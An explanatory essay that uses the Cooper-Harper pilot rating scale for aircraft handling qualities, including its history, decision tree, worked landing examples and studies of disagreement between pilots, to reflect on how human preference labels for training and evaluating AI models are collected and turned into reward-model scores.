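# What pilot rating scales for aircraft handling can teach the design of human feedback on AI

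## What are handling-quality ratings, and how do people rate AI?

Handling qualities are the characteristics of an aircraft that govern how easily and precisely a pilot can do the tasks its role requires. Test pilots have rated them numerically since the 1950s. Cooper and Harper (1969), in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, published the ten-point scale that most test pilots now use, on which 1 is best and 10 means that the pilot will lose control. Bailey, Jackson and colleagues (2009), in *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications*, still called it the internationally accepted standard. An evaluation pilot is one who flies an aircraft or simulator to judge its handling, and a configuration is the set of aircraft characteristics being judged.

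Labellers rate a chatbot by picking the better of two answers it gave to the same question, or by scoring a single answer out of five. Developers use these judgments to train the next version of the system or to evaluate the current one. This practice developed separately from pilot rating. Nobody seems to have published a study that applies the Cooper-Harper scale to labels for training AI, so any lessons from aviation for AI feedback are still untested proposals.

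### The pilot, the aircraft and the task

Suppose one pilot lands two aircraft ten times each, and every touchdown is within the same few metres of the mark on the runway, at the same gentle rate of descent. In the first aircraft, the pilot makes a few small corrections on the way down and has attention to spare for the radio. In the second, the pilot makes corrections constantly, leaves two radio calls unanswered, and is exhausted after the tenth landing. An engineer who measured only the touchdowns would score the aircraft as equal, but the pilot would rate the second one worse.

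Cooper and Harper described this difference in terms of performance, workload and compensation. Performance is how precisely the pilot controls the aircraft. Workload is the combined physical and mental effort a task demands. Compensation is the extra effort and attention a pilot supplies to make up for an aircraft's deficiencies, so total workload is the work of the task itself plus compensation. In the example, the task is the same for both aircraft, so all the extra workload in the second is compensation.

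Compensation arises because a pilot and an aircraft act on each other. *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, Harper and Cooper's 1984 Wright Brothers Lecture, describes the pilot as deciding what the aircraft should do, comparing that with what it is doing, and moving the controls to reduce the difference. The pilot then sees and feels the aircraft respond, and corrects again. Engineers call this a closed loop. An aircraft flying without such corrections is "open loop", and the same aircraft can behave quite differently in the two conditions. In one of the lecture's examples, an aircraft settles at a commanded pitch rate without any overshoot, which looks like excellent damping on a chart, yet it oscillates when a pilot tries to land it. Engineers normally work from the open-loop chart while pilots experience the closed loop, so when they argue about "the response" they are often describing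 two different systems.

Almost anything in the control loop can change how an aircraft handles. Pilots describe an aircraft as quick and prone to overshooting its target when the stick forces are light, but call the same airframe sluggish when the forces are heavier. Displays, weather and the pilot's stress also affect handling, and Cooper and Harper thought all these factors so hard to separate that most tests measure their combined effect.

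The task matters as much as any of these. Harper and Cooper give the example of an aircraft that responds well except for a 150-millisecond delay in pitch. The pilot hardly notices the delay in vigorous manoeuvring. But when the pilot tries to stop the nose on a chosen point and hold it there, the same delay causes a pilot-induced oscillation, an unwanted back-and-forth motion produced by pilot and aircraft reacting to each other. Each correction takes effect late, so the pilot adds more in the meantime, and the nose swings past the point and has to come back.

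The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) reproduces the flight recording of a severe case in an early T-38 trainer on 26 January 1960. It began as a small oscillation between the aircraft and its automatic stabilising system, while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. The pilot switched the system off and took over to steady the nose. Within about one cycle, the aircraft was swinging between plus and minus 5 g (five times the force of gravity) slightly more than once a second. The swings grew to 8 g, close to the airframe's design limits, and ended when the pilot stopped trying to control them.

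The council's committee disliked the traditional name because it implies that the pilot is to blame. The committee judged that most severe cases come from deficiencies in the aircraft's design, above all in the flight control system. The aircraft would ordinarily remain stable with only that system in control. The fault exists only while somebody is flying, so inspecting the aircraft by itself can miss it. Cooper and Harper gave the tendency its own list of six graded descriptions, separate from the ten-point scale.

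### Why instruments did not replace the pilot

Relying on pilots' opinions is awkward in an engineering programme. Cooper and Harper seriously considered the obvious alternative of measuring how accurately the pilot and aircraft perform the task, and preferring the aircraft with the smaller errors.

Part of their answer was that the task engineers choose for a test may leave out the distractions, side duties and stress of the real mission, so an aircraft that handles well in the test may still handle poorly on the mission.

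Their more important reason was that a pilot is an "adaptive controller". A pilot told to perform well will get essentially the same precision from a wide range of aircraft, but the harder ones will take up capacity that should have gone to other duties and to planning ahead. Measured errors may therefore not differ between two aircraft, even when one is plainly less fit for the mission. Harper and Cooper added in 1984 that this adaptation makes the pilot more aware of the difference, since the pilot is doing the extra work.

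Engineers could also try to record the pilot's effort. Some earlier experiments had found that ratings closely tracked physical effort, which engineers can compute by adding up the movements and forces on the controls over time. Cooper and Harper accepted those results but pointed out that they hold only if mental effort and attention were the same for each aircraft, and in 1969 there was no good way to measure those directly.

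Some of these reasons are more durable than others. Better test design would address the first, and the last was explicitly a complaint about the instruments of the day. The argument from adaptation would still hold with better equipment, but it shows only that precision is not enough, and leaves open whether some future instrument could capture effort too. Bailey and colleagues list later attempts, including cockpit expert systems, automated ratings from physiological data, and fuzzy logic (a way of computing with degrees of truth). They also cite programs that look for pilot-induced oscillation in flight recordings, but note that nobody had validated these against the handling-qualities process. In 2009 they concluded, in nearly the same words used in 1969, that pilot evaluation remained the only method of weighing performance and workload together. This conclusion rests on experienced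 people's judgment rather than a new experiment, but even the workload measure they recommend as a supplement, NASA's Task Load Index, is a rating scale.

Bailey and colleagues quote Harper and Cooper's caution that pilot ratings are subjective and can change with factors that engineers do not normally monitor. To address this, the pilot and engineer agree on a task in advance. The pilot then answers three yes-or-no questions about it to arrive at a rating, and explains in comments what was wrong with the aircraft. Cooper and Harper regarded the rating as shorthand for the pilot's fuller assessment, and they complained that engineers neglected the comments more than any other part of the data.

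### From a labeller's choice to a trained model

AI developers turned to human judgment because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. But people can usually tell a better answer from a worse one, and they find this much easier than writing a good one themselves. Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes use of this ability. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; revised November 2026) describes the technique in three steps.

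Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human labellers' judgments of its outputs and fit a reward model to those judgments. The reward model is typically another language model, altered to produce a single numerical score for any answer to any prompt. In the last step, the original model answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm adjusts the original model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. A penalty keeps the model from changing too much. No person has to read the answers in this step because the reward model replaces the labellers, but any confusion in their labels carries over into the training.

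A labeller can score one answer at a time, say from 1 (very poor, incorrect or unhelpful) to 5 (excellent). More often, the labeller makes a preference comparison by choosing the better of two outputs. In many interfaces, labellers also rate how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight steps from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. Even then, developers commonly reduce the rating to A or B before they fit the reward model. Developers can also turn scores into comparisons by pairing the highest-scoring answer with one picked at random from the rest.

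To get from choices to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a classical statistical model of paired comparisons. Write *a* for the score of answer A and *b* for the score of answer B. Then:

P(labeller prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference *a* − *b*. It is close to 0 when B scores far higher, one half when the scores are equal, and close to 1 when A scores far higher. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so labellers should pick A about 73 times in 100.

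Fitting the reward model reverses this calculation. Engineers start with the labellers' choices and adjust the model until its scores make those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller picked A and 1.31 if the labeller picked B, and the more surprising choice changes the scores more.

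Only the difference between the two scores counts. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73 per cent as scores of 2 and 1, so a score of 2 does not by itself show whether an answer is good. Winning a comparison does not show this either because, as Lambert notes, both answers may be wrong and the preferred one merely less so. Cooper and Harper, by contrast, intended the pilot to judge whether a configuration is acceptable for its task, not to rank it against the one flown before.

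The formula also combines different qualities of an answer into one score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats the formula as a local approximation in which the score represents whatever aspects of the answers the labeller happened to use. One labeller may prefer A for its accuracy and another for its tone, but if they record only the letter A, their records are identical. A pilot's comments are meant to record such differences.

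Developers use some labels to train a model and others only to evaluate it. A training label changes the model through the reward model, while an evaluation label measures the model as it stands, so that people can compare it with others or decide whether to release it. The labeller may see the same screen in both cases. Developers still pay people for both kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) among the jobs of its crowd workers. Pilot ratings are closer to evaluation labels. They do lead to changes in aircraft, but through engineers, who can ask the pilot what the trouble was.

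A rubric is a written list of criteria that a person or a model uses to score an output. For a request to suggest five museum artefacts, one criterion might be that the answer contains exactly five. A model judge is an AI model that rates outputs in place of a person. Lambert estimates that each model judgment costs less than one cent, compared with a dollar or more for a human preference.

Preference training is now one of several stages. Models also learn from problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics. Human preferences matter most for style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, where a labeller's impression is also hardest to check.

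### What kind of number comes out

Both fields have to turn an expert's overall impression, whether of an aircraft on approach or an answer on a screen, into data that people who weren't there can use to design a control system or fit a reward model. Numbers are easy to share, but people often do arithmetic with them too, and how much arithmetic is valid depends on the kind of scale.

An ordinal scale puts things in order without showing how far apart they are. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the gap between first and second may be a hundredth of a second or a minute. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in number mean equal differences in whatever the scale measures.

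Cooper and Harper wanted an interval scale but accepted that theirs was ordinal. They could not show that its steps were equal because there was no independent measure of quality to compare it with. They noted that temperature may rise evenly with the heat added to a material, but comfort does not rise evenly with temperature. Similarly, an aircraft whose rating slips from 2 to 3 may not have lost as much quality as one that slips from 6 to 7. They expected engineers to treat the steps as equal anyway, and advised them not to base an analysis on that assumption alone.

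Marks out of five for an AI answer have the same weakness. Reward-model scores do have equal steps, because under the preference formula a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of being preferred by about 2.7 anywhere on the scale. But the steps measure how reliably labellers choose one answer over another, which is not the same as how much better that answer is. If nearly every labeller notices a tidier layout and only a few notice a serious factual error, the layout will make a bigger difference to the score than the error.

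## How does the Cooper-Harper decision tree turn a judgment into a number?

The 1969 scale is a flow chart. The pilot answers up to three yes-or-no questions, which narrow the ten possible ratings to at most three, and then chooses among those by reading short descriptions. Cooper and Harper settled on this layout after about ten years' experience with two simpler scales, both of which had confused some users.

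### The scales of 1957 and after

Early researchers of aircraft handling tended to invent a new rating scale for each programme. In 1957, George Cooper, a test pilot at the Ames laboratory in California, published the first scale that came into wide use. According to NASA's biography of Cooper, it was meant to let pilots rate precisely what they had judged by little more than intuition.

Cooper tied every number to the aircraft's intended use, and drew lines between satisfactory and unsatisfactory aircraft and between acceptable and unacceptable ones. A 1 was excellent and a 9 was uncontrollable. The 10 was more or less a joke. *Pilot Rating Techniques for the Estimation and Evaluation of Handling Qualities* (McDonnell, 1968) reprints a version in which the mission column for a 10 reads "What mission?" and the pilot "did not get back to report".

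The middle of Cooper's scale was confusing. A 5 meant that the aircraft was unacceptable for normal operation, while a 6, which was supposed to be a worse rating, meant that it was acceptable in an emergency, such as the failure of the automatic system that steadies it. A pilot whose aircraft was working perfectly had to imagine a failure to use that part of the scale. Cooper also had separate columns for whether the pilot could accomplish the primary mission and whether the pilot could land. At both 5 and 6, the answer was "doubtful" for the mission and "yes" for landing, so it was unclear which of the two the number described.

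Robert Harper's group at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo removed the emergencies and relied mostly on single adjectives. From 1 to 10, these were excellent, good, fair, fair, poor, bad, bad, very bad, dangerous and unflyable. Two of the scale's three category boundaries fell between the two ratings called "fair" (3 and 4) and the two called "bad" (6 and 7), so a pilot who chose "bad" still had not decided whether the aircraft was acceptable. McDonnell also objected that the adjectives switched from degrees of goodness to safety ("dangerous") and then controllability ("unflyable"). Many pilots found such brief descriptions of little help.

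Cooper and Harper presented a joint revision in 1966 and invited comments. Users generally preferred it, but some of its words had different connotations in the United States, England and France. "Acceptable" caused the most argument. After one test of a transport aircraft's landing approach, an airline pilot said that the airline would not accept anything rated worse than 4.5. Yet the pilot had rated some configurations 5 or 6, which the scale defined as acceptable. Cooper and Harper explain that the pilot had rated the aircraft on what a pilot could use, but was talking afterwards about what an airline would buy.

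In the final version, Cooper and Harper replaced "acceptable" with "tolerable" and gave each category a short definition instead of relying on a single adjective. They also removed every reference to emergencies. To test how an aircraft handles after a failure, engineers now present the aircraft with that failure as a separate configuration, and the pilot normally rates it as though the failure lasted for the whole task. An early draft mentioned the pilot's skill in the descriptions of ratings 8 and 9, which they replaced with the effort needed to stay in control.

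Cooper and Harper kept the existing numbering. Some critics wanted 10 to be the best rating, but engineers were so used to drawing boundaries at 3.5 and 6.5 that reversing the scale would have caused more confusion than it resolved. NATO's aerospace research group adopted the scale as its standard, according to the preface of the NATO edition of Cooper and Harper's report.

### Three questions

The questions are meaningless until the pilot and the engineer agree on the required operation, which is what the pilot must accomplish and under what conditions. They must also agree on how precisely the pilot must do it, setting a tighter standard called desired performance and a looser one called adequate performance.

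The pilot starts at the bottom of the chart with "Is it controllable?" This is usually an easy question, but it applies to the whole required operation. If a fighter pilot can keep control only by concentrating on nothing else and refusing some of the manoeuvres that combat demands, the answer is no and the rating is 10, even though the aircraft is controllable in an ordinary sense. Harper and Cooper also give a 10 for a growing pilot-induced oscillation that appears in air combat and stops when the pilot gives up the fight, because the pilot cannot judge controllability by an easier operation than the one required.

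If the answer is yes, the pilot next answers "Is adequate performance attainable with a tolerable pilot workload?" The answer is "no" if the pilot can't meet the adequate standard, or can meet it only with more effort than anyone should have to make in that operation. A "no" leads to a rating of 7, 8 or 9. Cooper and Harper deliberately combined precision and effort in one question. They had considered giving each rating its own levels of performance and workload, but pilots trade one for the other so freely that the descriptions would have contradicted each other.

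The last question is "Is it satisfactory without improvement?" An aircraft can be satisfactory without being perfect, or even good, as long as the pilot wouldn't ask for a change. Harper and Cooper say the pilot should answer yes if fixing the remaining faults would make the aircraft nicer to fly but wouldn't make the operation significantly easier or more precise. A "no" leads to a rating of 4, 5 or 6, and a "yes" to 1, 2 or 3.

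Each "no" on the chart also has a consequence printed beside it. Improvement is mandatory for a 10, deficiencies "require" improvement from 7 to 9, and they "warrant" improvement from 4 to 6. An engineer who receives a 6 therefore knows that the pilot would put up with the aircraft but wants it fixed. A developer who receives a 4 out of 5 for a chatbot's answer can't tell whether the rater wants it improved unless somebody has defined the marks to show this.

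### Choosing among the last three ratings

Cooper and Harper's descriptions of the ten ratings come to this:

| Rating | Aircraft | Demands on the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent, highly desirable | Desired performance; compensation not a factor |
| 2 | Good, negligible deficiencies | Same as for 1 |
| 3 | Fair, some mildly unpleasant deficiencies | Desired performance with minimal compensation |
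| 4 | Minor but annoying deficiencies | Desired performance with moderate compensation |
| 5 | Moderately objectionable deficiencies | Adequate performance with considerable compensation |
| 6 | Very objectionable but tolerable deficiencies | Adequate performance with extensive compensation |
| 7 | Major deficiencies | Adequate performance out of reach with tolerable compensation; control not in question |
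| 8 | Major deficiencies | Considerable compensation needed for control |
| 9 | Major deficiencies | Intense compensation needed to keep control |
| 10 | Major deficiencies | Loss of control at some point in the operation |

Neighbouring ratings differ in different ways down the table. Ratings 1 to 3 are distinguished mainly by their adjectives, and the demands on the pilot are identical for a 1 and a 2. From 4 to 6, the pilot considers which standard of performance was achievable and how much compensation it took. From 7 to 9, precision matters little, and the pilot considers how close the aircraft is to going out of control. At 9, the pilot needs intense effort to keep control while still doing the task.

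Some pilots skip the questions and look for the description that fits best, but the descriptions alone don't distinguish the ratings clearly enough. The question about adequate performance separates a 6 from a 7, and someone who only compared "very objectionable" with "major" could easily choose either. Cooper and Harper thought that most pilots in practice go back and forth between the questions and descriptions until the two agree. Engineers have tried using a computer to make pilots follow the tree in order.

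Answering one question differently can change a rating by several points. Bailey and colleagues describe a 1981 programme in which pilots achieved desired performance in some configurations that rolled extremely abruptly, though they had to move the controls smoothly and deliberately to avoid being thrown about. Some pilots gave these configurations a 4 because they considered the compensation only moderate. Others gave them a 7 because they found the fault so objectionable that it had to be fixed. On the printed scale, a 7 means that adequate performance is out of reach, so the rating makes sense from a pilot who has just achieved desired performance only if that pilot considered the workload intolerable.

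Pilots who cannot decide sometimes give a half rating. A 4.5 means that neither 4 nor 5 seems right, and engineers usually accept it, though reluctantly. But 3.5, 6.5 and 9.5 fall on the boundaries set by the decision tree's three questions. A pilot who gives a 6.5 hasn't said whether adequate performance was attainable with a tolerable workload, and Harper and Cooper considered the pilot the person best qualified to say. The 1969 report discourages these three ratings, and NASA's briefing slides for pilots evaluating its Orion spacecraft prohibit them. Engineers still draw lines on charts at 3.5 and 6.5, but only to separate groups of ratings.

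Ratings finer than half a point are hardly ever justified. If a pilot rates two configurations 5 but prefers one, the difference belongs in the comments.

Harper and Cooper also recommend that pilots go through the whole tree each time they give a rating, preferably aloud, with the engineer listening. When three ratings remain, the pilot says why two of them don't fit. This makes a skipped question obvious. It should also expose misunderstandings, since an engineer who hears "not a 4, because I never got desired performance" can check whether the pilot means the same thing by "desired" as the engineer does. The recommendation comes from long experience, and Harper and Cooper cite no experiment comparing ratings given aloud with ratings given silently.

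### Three landings

The offset landing is a common test of handling near the ground. The pilot approaches parallel to the runway but to one side of it, by 250 feet in Bailey and colleagues' text and 300 feet in their diagram. In the diagram, the pilot sidesteps at 200 feet above the ground to line up with the runway, then lands. The sidestep forces the pilot to roll and pitch the aircraft quickly and then stop those motions precisely. A straight approach in calm air might need so few corrections that a bad aircraft would seem fine.

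The table below gives their standards for the task, followed by three imagined landings, each in a different aircraft. The threshold is the start of the usable landing surface, and the sink rate is the speed of descent at touchdown.

| | Desired | Adequate | Landing A | Landing B | Landing C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feet past the threshold | 1,000 to 1,500 | 750 to 2,250 | 1,200 | 1,250 | 2,400 |
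| Feet from the centreline | Within 10 | Within 27 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| Sink rate, feet per second | Under 4 | Under 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Pilot-induced oscillation | None | No rule given | None | While lining up | None |

Pilots don't normally rate an aircraft on one landing. The Orion pilots, for example, gave a single rating for two runs and could ask for a third. We will therefore assume that each landing is typical of its aircraft.

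In landing A, the pilot sidesteps, levels the wings with one small extra correction, and touches down well inside the desired zone. The aircraft is controllable, its performance is better than adequate for a modest effort, and the pilot wouldn't ask for any changes, which leaves ratings 1, 2 and 3. The controls felt slightly heavy in the sidestep, a mildly unpleasant deficiency that required minimal compensation. The pilot rejects 1 and 2 because compensation was a factor, though barely, and gives a 3.

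Landing B is the best of the three by every touchdown measurement. But as the pilot lined up with the runway, the wings rocked from side to side, and each attempt to level them started the next swing. The pilot stopped the rocking by making very small, slow movements, and had little attention left for anything else until the wheels touched. An engineer with only the touchdown data would call this desired performance. Harper and Cooper say that it is not, whatever the touchdown figures. Bailey and colleagues make this explicit by writing "No PIO" (pilot-induced oscillation) into the desired standard, which also reminds pilots to look for the problem.

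The aircraft in landing B was controllable, and its performance was adequate if the pilot considers the effort tolerable. It clearly wasn't satisfactory without improvement, which leaves ratings of 4, 5 and 6. A 4 requires desired performance, which the oscillation ruled out. A 5 is for considerable compensation, but the pilot was doing almost nothing except compensating, so the rating is 6.

That result depends on Bailey and colleagues having set no rule about oscillation in the adequate column, although they remark that such a landing is arguably not adequate either. If the pilot and engineer had agreed on that before the test, the answer to the adequacy question would be no and the rating would be at least 7. If the pilot could have stopped the oscillation only by abandoning the landing, the rating would be 10.

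In landing C the aircraft is sluggish. The pilot works as hard as the task could reasonably demand and still floats 150 feet beyond the adequate zone, though never in danger of losing control. Adequate performance is not attainable with a tolerable workload, so the pilot must choose between 7, 8 and 9. Ratings of 8 and 9 are for aircraft that are hard to keep under control at all, so the pilot gives this one a 7.

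Pilots following NASA's Orion slides might have given landing C a worse rating. The slides list 8 and 9 for inadequate performance, with 10 if the pilot loses control, and list 7 only for desired or adequate performance. This conflicts with the 1969 chart, which describes a 7 as a case where adequate performance is out of reach but control is not in question. The slides do agree with the chart about landing B, since they have pilots classify performance partly by how the vehicle got to the end point.

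### Why pilots avoid giving a 1

None of the three ratings depended on the other two landings. Cooper and Harper intended the scale to be absolute, so that a 6 means the same thing whether the previous aircraft was superb or dreadful. They thought that concentrating on one configuration tends to make the pilot forget the last one. They offered no measurements to support this, and they warned pilots against becoming engrossed in comparisons, which suggests that they could not rely on pilots forgetting. They considered a second scale for comparing individual characteristics of aircraft, but dropped the idea because two scales might confuse people.

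Pilots still compare aircraft with one another at the top of the scale. They are reluctant to call an aircraft excellent in case the next one is better than anything they had thought possible. This would be sensible if a 1 were reserved for the best aircraft in the world, and Cooper's original wording for a 1, "excellent, includes optimum", suggests that it is. The 1969 wording, "excellent, highly desirable", can apply to any number of aircraft. Bailey and colleagues recommend telling pilots explicitly that a 1 does not mean optimal and encouraging them to use the entire scale.

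Pilots' reluctance to give a 1 probably does limited harm, because a pilot who gives a 2 instead has still answered all three questions the same way, and the aircraft stays in Level 1. It matters more to engineers who use the best ratings to choose among several good designs.

### The missing side of the card

Cooper and Harper's scale was a two-sided card, with the decision tree on the front and definitions of compensation, handling qualities, mission, performance, role, task and workload on the back. Over the years, people copied the front without the back. By 1984, Cooper and Harper were complaining that almost everybody used the scale but few had access to the report explaining it, and they asked for the report to circulate as widely as the chart. Defense Acquisition Magazine (2025) calls the scale the foundation of most pilot rating scales in aviation research, development and certification,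 but its illustration still shows only the front.

The definitions matter because pilots would give different ratings if they took several of the words in their ordinary sense. An aircraft's "performance", for instance, usually means how fast, high or far it can fly. A pilot who confuses compensation with total workload could rate a good aircraft poorly because the task was hard. Bailey and colleagues advise going over the definitions in the briefing before every test and having the same engineers brief each pilot.

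Restoring the back of the card would still leave the words "minimal", "moderate", "considerable", "extensive" and "intense", which grade compensation, undefined. Their order is clear enough, but the pilot must decide where "considerable" ends and "extensive" begins, and when a workload stops being "tolerable".

### Desired performance at too high a price

The descriptions for ratings 4 to 6 also leave a gap. Rating 4 describes desired performance with moderate compensation, while ratings 5 and 6 describe adequate performance with considerable and extensive compensation. A pilot may well achieve desired performance by working extremely hard, but no rating describes that combination.

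Harper and Cooper acknowledged this in 1984. They thought such an aircraft was worse than a 4 and should get a 5. The pilot can check by aiming only for adequate performance and noting how much compensation that takes. If it takes considerable compensation, 5 is correct, but if it takes only moderate or minimal compensation, the pilot should give a 4.5. This is the only case in which they prescribe a half rating, and it is consistent with the tree because every question has the same answer for a 4 and a 5.

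The check is reasonable, but a pilot who aims for a looser standard also controls the aircraft less tightly, and some faults appear only under tight control. Bailey and colleagues point out that a pilot who relaxes may fail to provoke the fault and may even achieve desired performance. They expect an experienced evaluation pilot to recognise that staying "out of the loop" is a form of compensation and to rate accordingly, but a less experienced one might conclude that the aircraft is easy to fly. For consistent ratings, they recommend that pilots always try for desired performance. A pilot can follow this recommendation and still make the check by easing off only after a serious attempt at the desired standard, and by describing both attempts in the comments.

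## How much do trained pilots disagree, and can their ratings be averaged?

Test pilots who rate the same aircraft often differ by a point or two on the ten-point scale, and in one recent study they differed by seven. A pilot who rates the same aircraft twice usually stays within a point of the first rating, so much of the scatter seems to come from lasting differences between pilots. Averaging the ratings cancels random errors, but it only hides these differences of opinion.

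### The same pilot, twice

Harper and Cooper recommend that engineers present some configurations a second time under a new number, so that the pilot does not recognise them. They expect a pilot's ratings of one configuration to stay less than a point from their central value. Larger variation would make them suspect that something in the experiment was out of control.

Gedeon analysed a poll of experienced sailplane pilots in *The Statistical Treatment of Pilot Opinions on Flying Qualities* and presented the results in Munich in 1968. Four of the pilots filled in questionnaires for the same sailplane twice by mistake, which gave 348 pairs of ratings. In more than 93 per cent of the pairs, the two ratings differed by no more than one point.

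This agrees with Harper and Cooper's expectation but supports it weakly. There were only four pilots, and they were filling in a form about aircraft they already had opinions on, whereas a pilot who has just flown an unfamiliar configuration has no settled opinion to repeat.

### Different pilots, the same aircraft

Taylor and Iliff (1969), in *Fixed-Base Simulator Pilot Rating Surveys for Predicting Lateral-Directional Handling Qualities*, measured how much pilots' ratings differ. At NASA's Flight Research Center in California, 18 pilots rated how well a series of simulated aircraft rolled and held their heading. The simulator had a seat, a stick, instruments and a screen, but no motion, working rudder pedals or turbulence. There were 22 configurations, three of them only for practice. Each pilot began with one easy configuration and two very difficult ones to get a sense of the range. None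 of the pilots knew the settings.

For each pilot, Taylor and Iliff calculated a standard deviation, here the typical distance between that pilot's ratings and the average of all 18 pilots. The median was about 1.3 points, so roughly half of all ratings fell within a point of the average. The standard deviations ranged from 0.78 for the most typical pilots to 2.69 for the least typical. The least typical pilot was also 1.8 to 2.9 points from the average on each of five further sets of ratings, which looks more like a consistent way of judging aircraft than chance.

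The scatter was smallest for good aircraft, with a standard deviation of about 1, rose to about 2 in the middle of the scale, and fell again for very bad aircraft. It is smaller near the ends partly because pilots can't give ratings below 1 or above 10. Taylor and Iliff reproduced most of the pattern by assuming that opinions had a standard deviation of 2 at every level of quality and counting any opinion beyond the ends of the scale as a 1 or a 10.

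A standard deviation of 2 is a serious problem in the middle of the scale, where the boundaries between categories lie. If an aircraft's average rating is 5, about a third of pilots would rate it better than 3 or worse than 7. The first group would be satisfied with the aircraft as it is, while the second would say it requires improvement.

The conditions did not favour agreement. Taylor and Iliff used the older list of adjectives from Harper's group, in which "fair" and "bad" were ambiguous. They suggested manoeuvres but let pilots change them, and they specified no mission for the main set of ratings. The scatter did not shrink when they named a mission, such as fighter, bomber or supersonic airliner. However, they described each mission in only a sentence or two, so the pilots may still have had quite different operations in mind.

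Six engineers, some of whom had never been pilots, rated the same configurations. The standard deviations of their ratings were between 1.0 and 1.8, and Taylor and Iliff saw no significant difference between them and the pilots. At least on this very simple simulator, professional flying experience did not bring people's ratings closer together.

Gedeon's poll was much larger, with 532 questionnaires on 35 types of sailplane. Gedeon examined 175 sets of ratings of particular characteristics for the five types that the most pilots had rated, with 38 to 70 pilots for each type. (On Gedeon's version of the scale 10 is best, but this doesn't affect the spread.) Nearly nine in ten of the sets were close to a binomial distribution, with most ratings near the average and fewer further away, as if each rating were 1 plus the number of heads in nine tosses of a biased coin.

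In another 8 per cent of cases, the ratings fell into two groups. All of these cases involved bad characteristics, and Gedeon suggested that some pilots considered the characteristic essential while others thought it less important. The remaining 3 per cent or so were irregular and also involved bad characteristics. So pilots were most likely to be divided over faults, which engineers most need to know about.

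The widest disagreement comes from a recent study of emergencies. Turazza, Macedo and Bidinotto, in *Handling Qualities Rating Scale*, used a moving simulator in Brazil with the dynamics of a Boeing 777. They report ratings from six pilots, although their table of participants lists seven. All were experienced test pilots, with an average of about 8,500 flying hours. They dealt with problems such as a dead engine, ice on the wings, and an elevator (the surface that pitches the nose up and down) that had lost 75 per cent of its effectiveness. In some scenarios, the experimenters also delayed the aircraft's response by reading the position of the pilot's stick only one to three times a second instead of 60.

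For one task, the pilots' ratings ranged from 2, a good aircraft with negligible deficiencies, to 9, an aircraft that takes intense effort to keep under control. On other tasks the ratings ranged from 2 to 7 and from 5 to 9. These pilots used the modern scale, followed a fixed procedure and had a briefing before each flight, so the older scale cannot explain their disagreement. However, the range of six ratings makes disagreement look larger than a standard deviation does, and these were unusual tasks in badly damaged aircraft.

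### How many pilots would it take?

If pilots' ratings vary this much, an engineer needs several pilots to establish that one aircraft is better than another. McDonnell used the t-test, a standard method of comparing two averages, to work out how many trials of each aircraft would show a one-point difference with 95 per cent confidence. The number increases as the ratings get worse, so an engineer would need a rough idea of the ratings before deciding how many trials to run.

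Taylor and Iliff's standard deviations can be used to estimate how many pilots a comparison needs. Suppose two aircraft truly differ by one point, a separate group of pilots rates each, and the engineer wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. By the textbook formula, each group needs about 16 pilots if the standard deviation is 1, about 27 if it is 1.3, and about 63 if it is 2. Recruiting that many can be hard, as Turazza and colleagues needed help from the manufacturer Embraer to find seven.

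Engineers need far fewer pilots if the same pilots rate both aircraft. A pilot who is a point harsher than everyone else will be harsh about both, so the difference between the two ratings will be unaffected. This doesn't help when engineers need to know whether a single aircraft is good enough, because a harsh pilot's rating of it will still be too harsh.

Gedeon supplied a formula for that situation. If *j* pilots rate an aircraft and their average is *x*, then nine times in ten the average will be within

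0.5 × √((*x* − 1)(10 − *x*) / *j*)

of the average that a very large number of pilots would give. In the middle of the scale, where *x* is 5.5, this comes to 2.25 points for a single pilot, 0.75 for nine pilots and 0.5 for about twenty. The margin is smaller towards the ends of the scale. Gedeon concluded that engineers should accept one pilot's opinion without reservation only in extreme cases.

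These methods all imply that excellent aircraft need fewer ratings than mediocre ones, but their results differ for very bad aircraft. By McDonnell's calculation, very bad aircraft need the most ratings. In Gedeon's formula and in Taylor and Iliff's data, however, the scatter in ratings narrows again near the bottom of the scale.

### Why pilots differ

Harper and Cooper believed that scattered ratings always have a reason, and they told engineers to look for it in the experiment before looking at the pilots.

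To find out why ratings differ, the engineer should first check whether the pilots agree on the required operation. Pilots with different ideas of what they are supposed to accomplish will emphasise different parts of the task, or even fly different tasks. The engineer should then check the standards of performance, since pilots may be aiming for different levels of precision or defining performance differently, and finally whether some pilots ignored the decision tree or understood the words on the scale differently.

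If none of this explains the scatter, Harper and Cooper turn to the pilot's background. Pilots who have flown only one or two types may not know how good an aircraft can be. They may also blame themselves for an aircraft's faults, because ordinary training teaches pilots to adapt to whatever aircraft they fly. In rare cases, in Harper and Cooper's experience, a pilot has a motive for giving a particular rating. The pilot may be an advocate of the design, want to look skilful, or be competing with other pilots for a mission and not want to draw attention to any difficulties.

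Harper and Cooper base the order of these causes on their experience and don't say how often each one occurs. They had made the same point in 1969, when they wrote that large disagreements usually come from incomplete planning. Some of the Brazilian results fit this explanation. In one turn after an engine failure, pilots used different control strategies, and Turazza and colleagues thought the pilots might have interpreted the request differently.

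Planning would not have resolved every disagreement so easily. In the 1981 programme with the abruptly rolling aircraft, the pilots who gave a 4 and those who gave a 7 could have agreed on every fact about the flight. To use the scale, each pilot had to decide whether having to move the controls so gently was tolerable, and they apparently decided differently.

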